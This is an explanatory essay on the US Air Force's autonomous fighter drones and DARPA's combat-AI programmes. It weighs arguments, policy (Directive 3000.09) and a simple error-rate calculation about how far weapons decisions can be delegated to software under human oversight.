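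In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it the largest evaluation of these aircraft to date. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) explains that Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command systems. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit prepares CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain.

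Bartlett expected the exercise to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA" and wanted it to answer basic technical questions, such as whether the button that designates a target works. Testers at that stage have to establish that the parts work together before they can learn much about how the aircraft would handle an unfamiliar opponent. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand, so outsiders do not know what kind of opposition the four aircraft will meet.

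### Why people keep the weapons

If brittleness alone had determined this division of work, people would presumably keep the tasks at which learned agents have failed. Most of the failures in games, robots and flight simulations are failures of manoeuvre. Runners fell over, drones crashed near a hovering opponent, and missile evaders did badly when the missile changed. Yet manoeuvring is what CCAs do for themselves. The decision that people keep, whether to fire at a particular target, hardly features in those experiments. (The Air Force program that misidentified missiles from a new angle is closer, since a weapon that chooses its own targets has to recognise them.)

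Workload better explains why the flying is delegated to the drone. A fighter pilot already has to fly one aircraft, manage sensor data, assess threats and decide when to release weapons. Flying a second aircraft by hand as well would be next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. A pilot who had to do this might be better off without the drone.

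Weapons may be an exception because errors with them can do more harm. Bad manoeuvring can lose the Air Force an uncrewed jet that it bought partly to keep crews out of danger, but shooting the wrong aircraft may kill a friendly crew or a planeload of civilians. Officials could therefore worry about brittleness in every task but insist on human control only where an error would be worst. In its release, the Air Force calls human oversight "a foundational principle" but gives no reason. That is consistent with this explanation, but any link to brittleness is an inference.

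The release also does not say whether the YFQ-44A's software was trained by reinforcement learning. If engineers wrote most of it by hand, the failures of learned agents are less directly relevant to it, although hand-written programs can also fail when an opponent does something their programmers did not expect.

The connection is much clearer for the battle-planning software in the DASH experiments. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude argued that people should check the software's plans because it had made errors, though he blamed these on the short schedule, not on unfamiliar conditions.

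### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

Another Air Force project lets software control ordinary fighters while a pilot sits in the cockpit. VENOM, a joint effort with DARPA that began under ACE, has fitted several F-16s with a kit that lets an AI agent operate the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. DARPA calls the tests human-on-the-loop, and the pilot can take back control with a switch.

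The switch is useful against brittleness because a pilot can use it whatever the cause of a mistake. But it is part of the experiment and would not carry over to combat, where DARPA plans for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft with nobody aboard to use it.

The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing agents for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* presents this as the next step now that AI systems routinely fly mock dogfights at close range. Distance gives a supervisor more time, since a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. However, both the pilot and the agent must then rely mainly on sensors to track the enemy, and the enemy can try to deceive those sensors.

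James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, came closer than most officials to citing brittleness. In DARPA's announcement, he said many hard questions remained about the "performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern warfare. He did not mention any particular failure, and an agent can perform badly in confusing conditions for reasons other than narrow training. He also did not propose giving the agents a smaller role. AIR addresses these doubts by testing the agents in more realistic fights, with the aim of putting them into service.

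### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Under the 2023 revision, both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a level or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

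The Air Force's rule for CCAs is therefore stricter than the directive. Its release describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous, and having a person select targets probably exempts the programme from the senior review. Avoiding that review would be an administrative reason to keep a person in the loop however well the software performs, though no official has given it as the motive in the accounts of these flights.

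The 2023 revision also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The 2012 version already mentioned adaptive adversaries, and it listed decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations as possible causes of failure. The Pentagon thus wrote a concern much like brittleness into policy seven years before Gleave and colleagues published their work on simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers. The policy itself links unfamiliar conditions to control, but those experiments cannot have inspired the link.

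Whether a weapon passes can depend on how testers interpret "adaptive". The word could describe a pilot who changes tactics between fights, as Banger did against Falco, or an opponent that practises against a frozen copy of the agent for millions of games. A weapon could pass a test against the first and fail against the second, as KataGo would have done after years of games against strong players.

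According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement. As reported, the principle would leave most of the choices about CCAs open, because "involved" could describe an operator who approves each shot or a commander who sets limits hours beforehand.

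### The case for delegating more

Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, argued for autonomy on the grounds of speed. In the 2023 New York Times article *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits*, he said that whether people had to make each individual decision would be the difference between winning and losing. After Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024, Copp reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall also said there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. His confidence came partly from that flight, in which the test team had chosen the opponent.

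How much control the drones are given also depends on how many each pilot supervises. Trevithick and Altman report that the Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. If a decision takes a pilot ten seconds, six drones that each need one decision a minute will take up all of the pilot's time. The October test with the F-22 involved a single drone.

Ben Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot writing on Shield AI's website, argues for larger numbers of uncrewed wingmen. Shield AI sells the software that would fly them. He says adversaries have eroded America's advantage in the air with modern fighters and layered air defences, and that uncrewed wingmen would help restore it because they are affordable, flexible and available in quantity. Bradley also notes that every generation brings new aircraft, tactics and threats. This supports his case for new equipment, but it is equally a reason to doubt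 software tested only against today's opponents.

A third argument concerns jamming, because an enemy that cuts the link between a drone and its operator also cuts off permission to fire. Shield AI advertises that Hivemind can continue a mission without satellite navigation or communications. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from picking new targets for itself after losing contact. Under that rule, a drone could still keep flying, go home or attack a target that an operator had already selected.

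### The case for delegating less

Paul Scharre, whose book told the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, does make brittleness central to his argument. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argues that machines lack people's flexibility when circumstances change, and that an autonomous weapon that goes wrong may repeat its mistake until someone manages to stop it. Drones that share software may also share a flaw, so an enemy who discovers how to defeat one may be able to defeat hundreds, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only one aircraft.

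Evidence of this kind did affect official advice about control in an older case, the Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people. A Defense Science Board task force found that the system's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired only a few missiles, while thousands of friendly flights crossed the area. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

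Patriot followed rules that engineers wrote, not learned ones, but its failure resembles that of an agent trained on the wrong mix of opponents. The actual missile threat was lighter than the one its designers had prepared for. Adding a person does not fully solve the problem, because the crew of the battery that shot down the British jet accepted the system's identification of it as a missile.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) objects to autonomous weapons, arguing that the law would struggle to hold commanders, programmers or manufacturers responsible for unlawful deaths the weapons caused. Better training would make such deaths rarer but wouldn't solve the problem, since even a very reliable weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to keep a person in charge of weapons even if the software beats every opponent anyone can devise.

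Escalation is another concern, even when every machine works as intended. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players did not intend. A single wargame is weak evidence of what states would do, but it shows how the speed that Kendall counted as an advantage could also leave leaders too little time to stop a fight.

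### How reliable the software would need to be

A simple calculation shows where brittleness enters the dispute. Suppose that jamming has cut a drone off from its operator and the drone could fire on its own judgement. Let $B$ be the value of a correct shot, $C$ the harm done by a wrong one, and $e$ the share of its shots that would be wrong. If holding fire counts as zero, letting the drone shoot is worthwhile on average only if

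$$(1-e)\,B > e\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If a wrong shot does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a program's error rate has to be below 1% for its shots to do more good than harm overall. The target recogniser was wrong 75% of the time after its sensor changed. A program with that error rate would do more good than harm only if a wrong shot did less than a third as much harm as a correct one did good.

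The condition does not depend on how often the enemy jams the link. Frequent jamming makes it more harmful to forbid the drone to fire, but it also leads to more wrong shots if the drone may fire, so it cannot justify delegating the decision to software that is too unreliable. The software may also be less reliable during jamming, because an enemy who chooses when to cut the link can use decoys or unfamiliar tactics at the same time. The relevant $e$ is therefore the error rate during such attacks.

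People can disagree about delegation because they estimate $e$ differently or because they assign different values to $C$, which depends on how they weigh civilian deaths, legal responsibility and the danger of a wider war. The error rate $e$ is difficult to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a wrong shot, and the result holds only for opponents and conditions like those in the trials. Most of those trials would have to take place in simulation, where an error in the simulator could make the software look safer than it is. By the start of December 2026, the Air Force had announced one live missile firing from each type of CCA.
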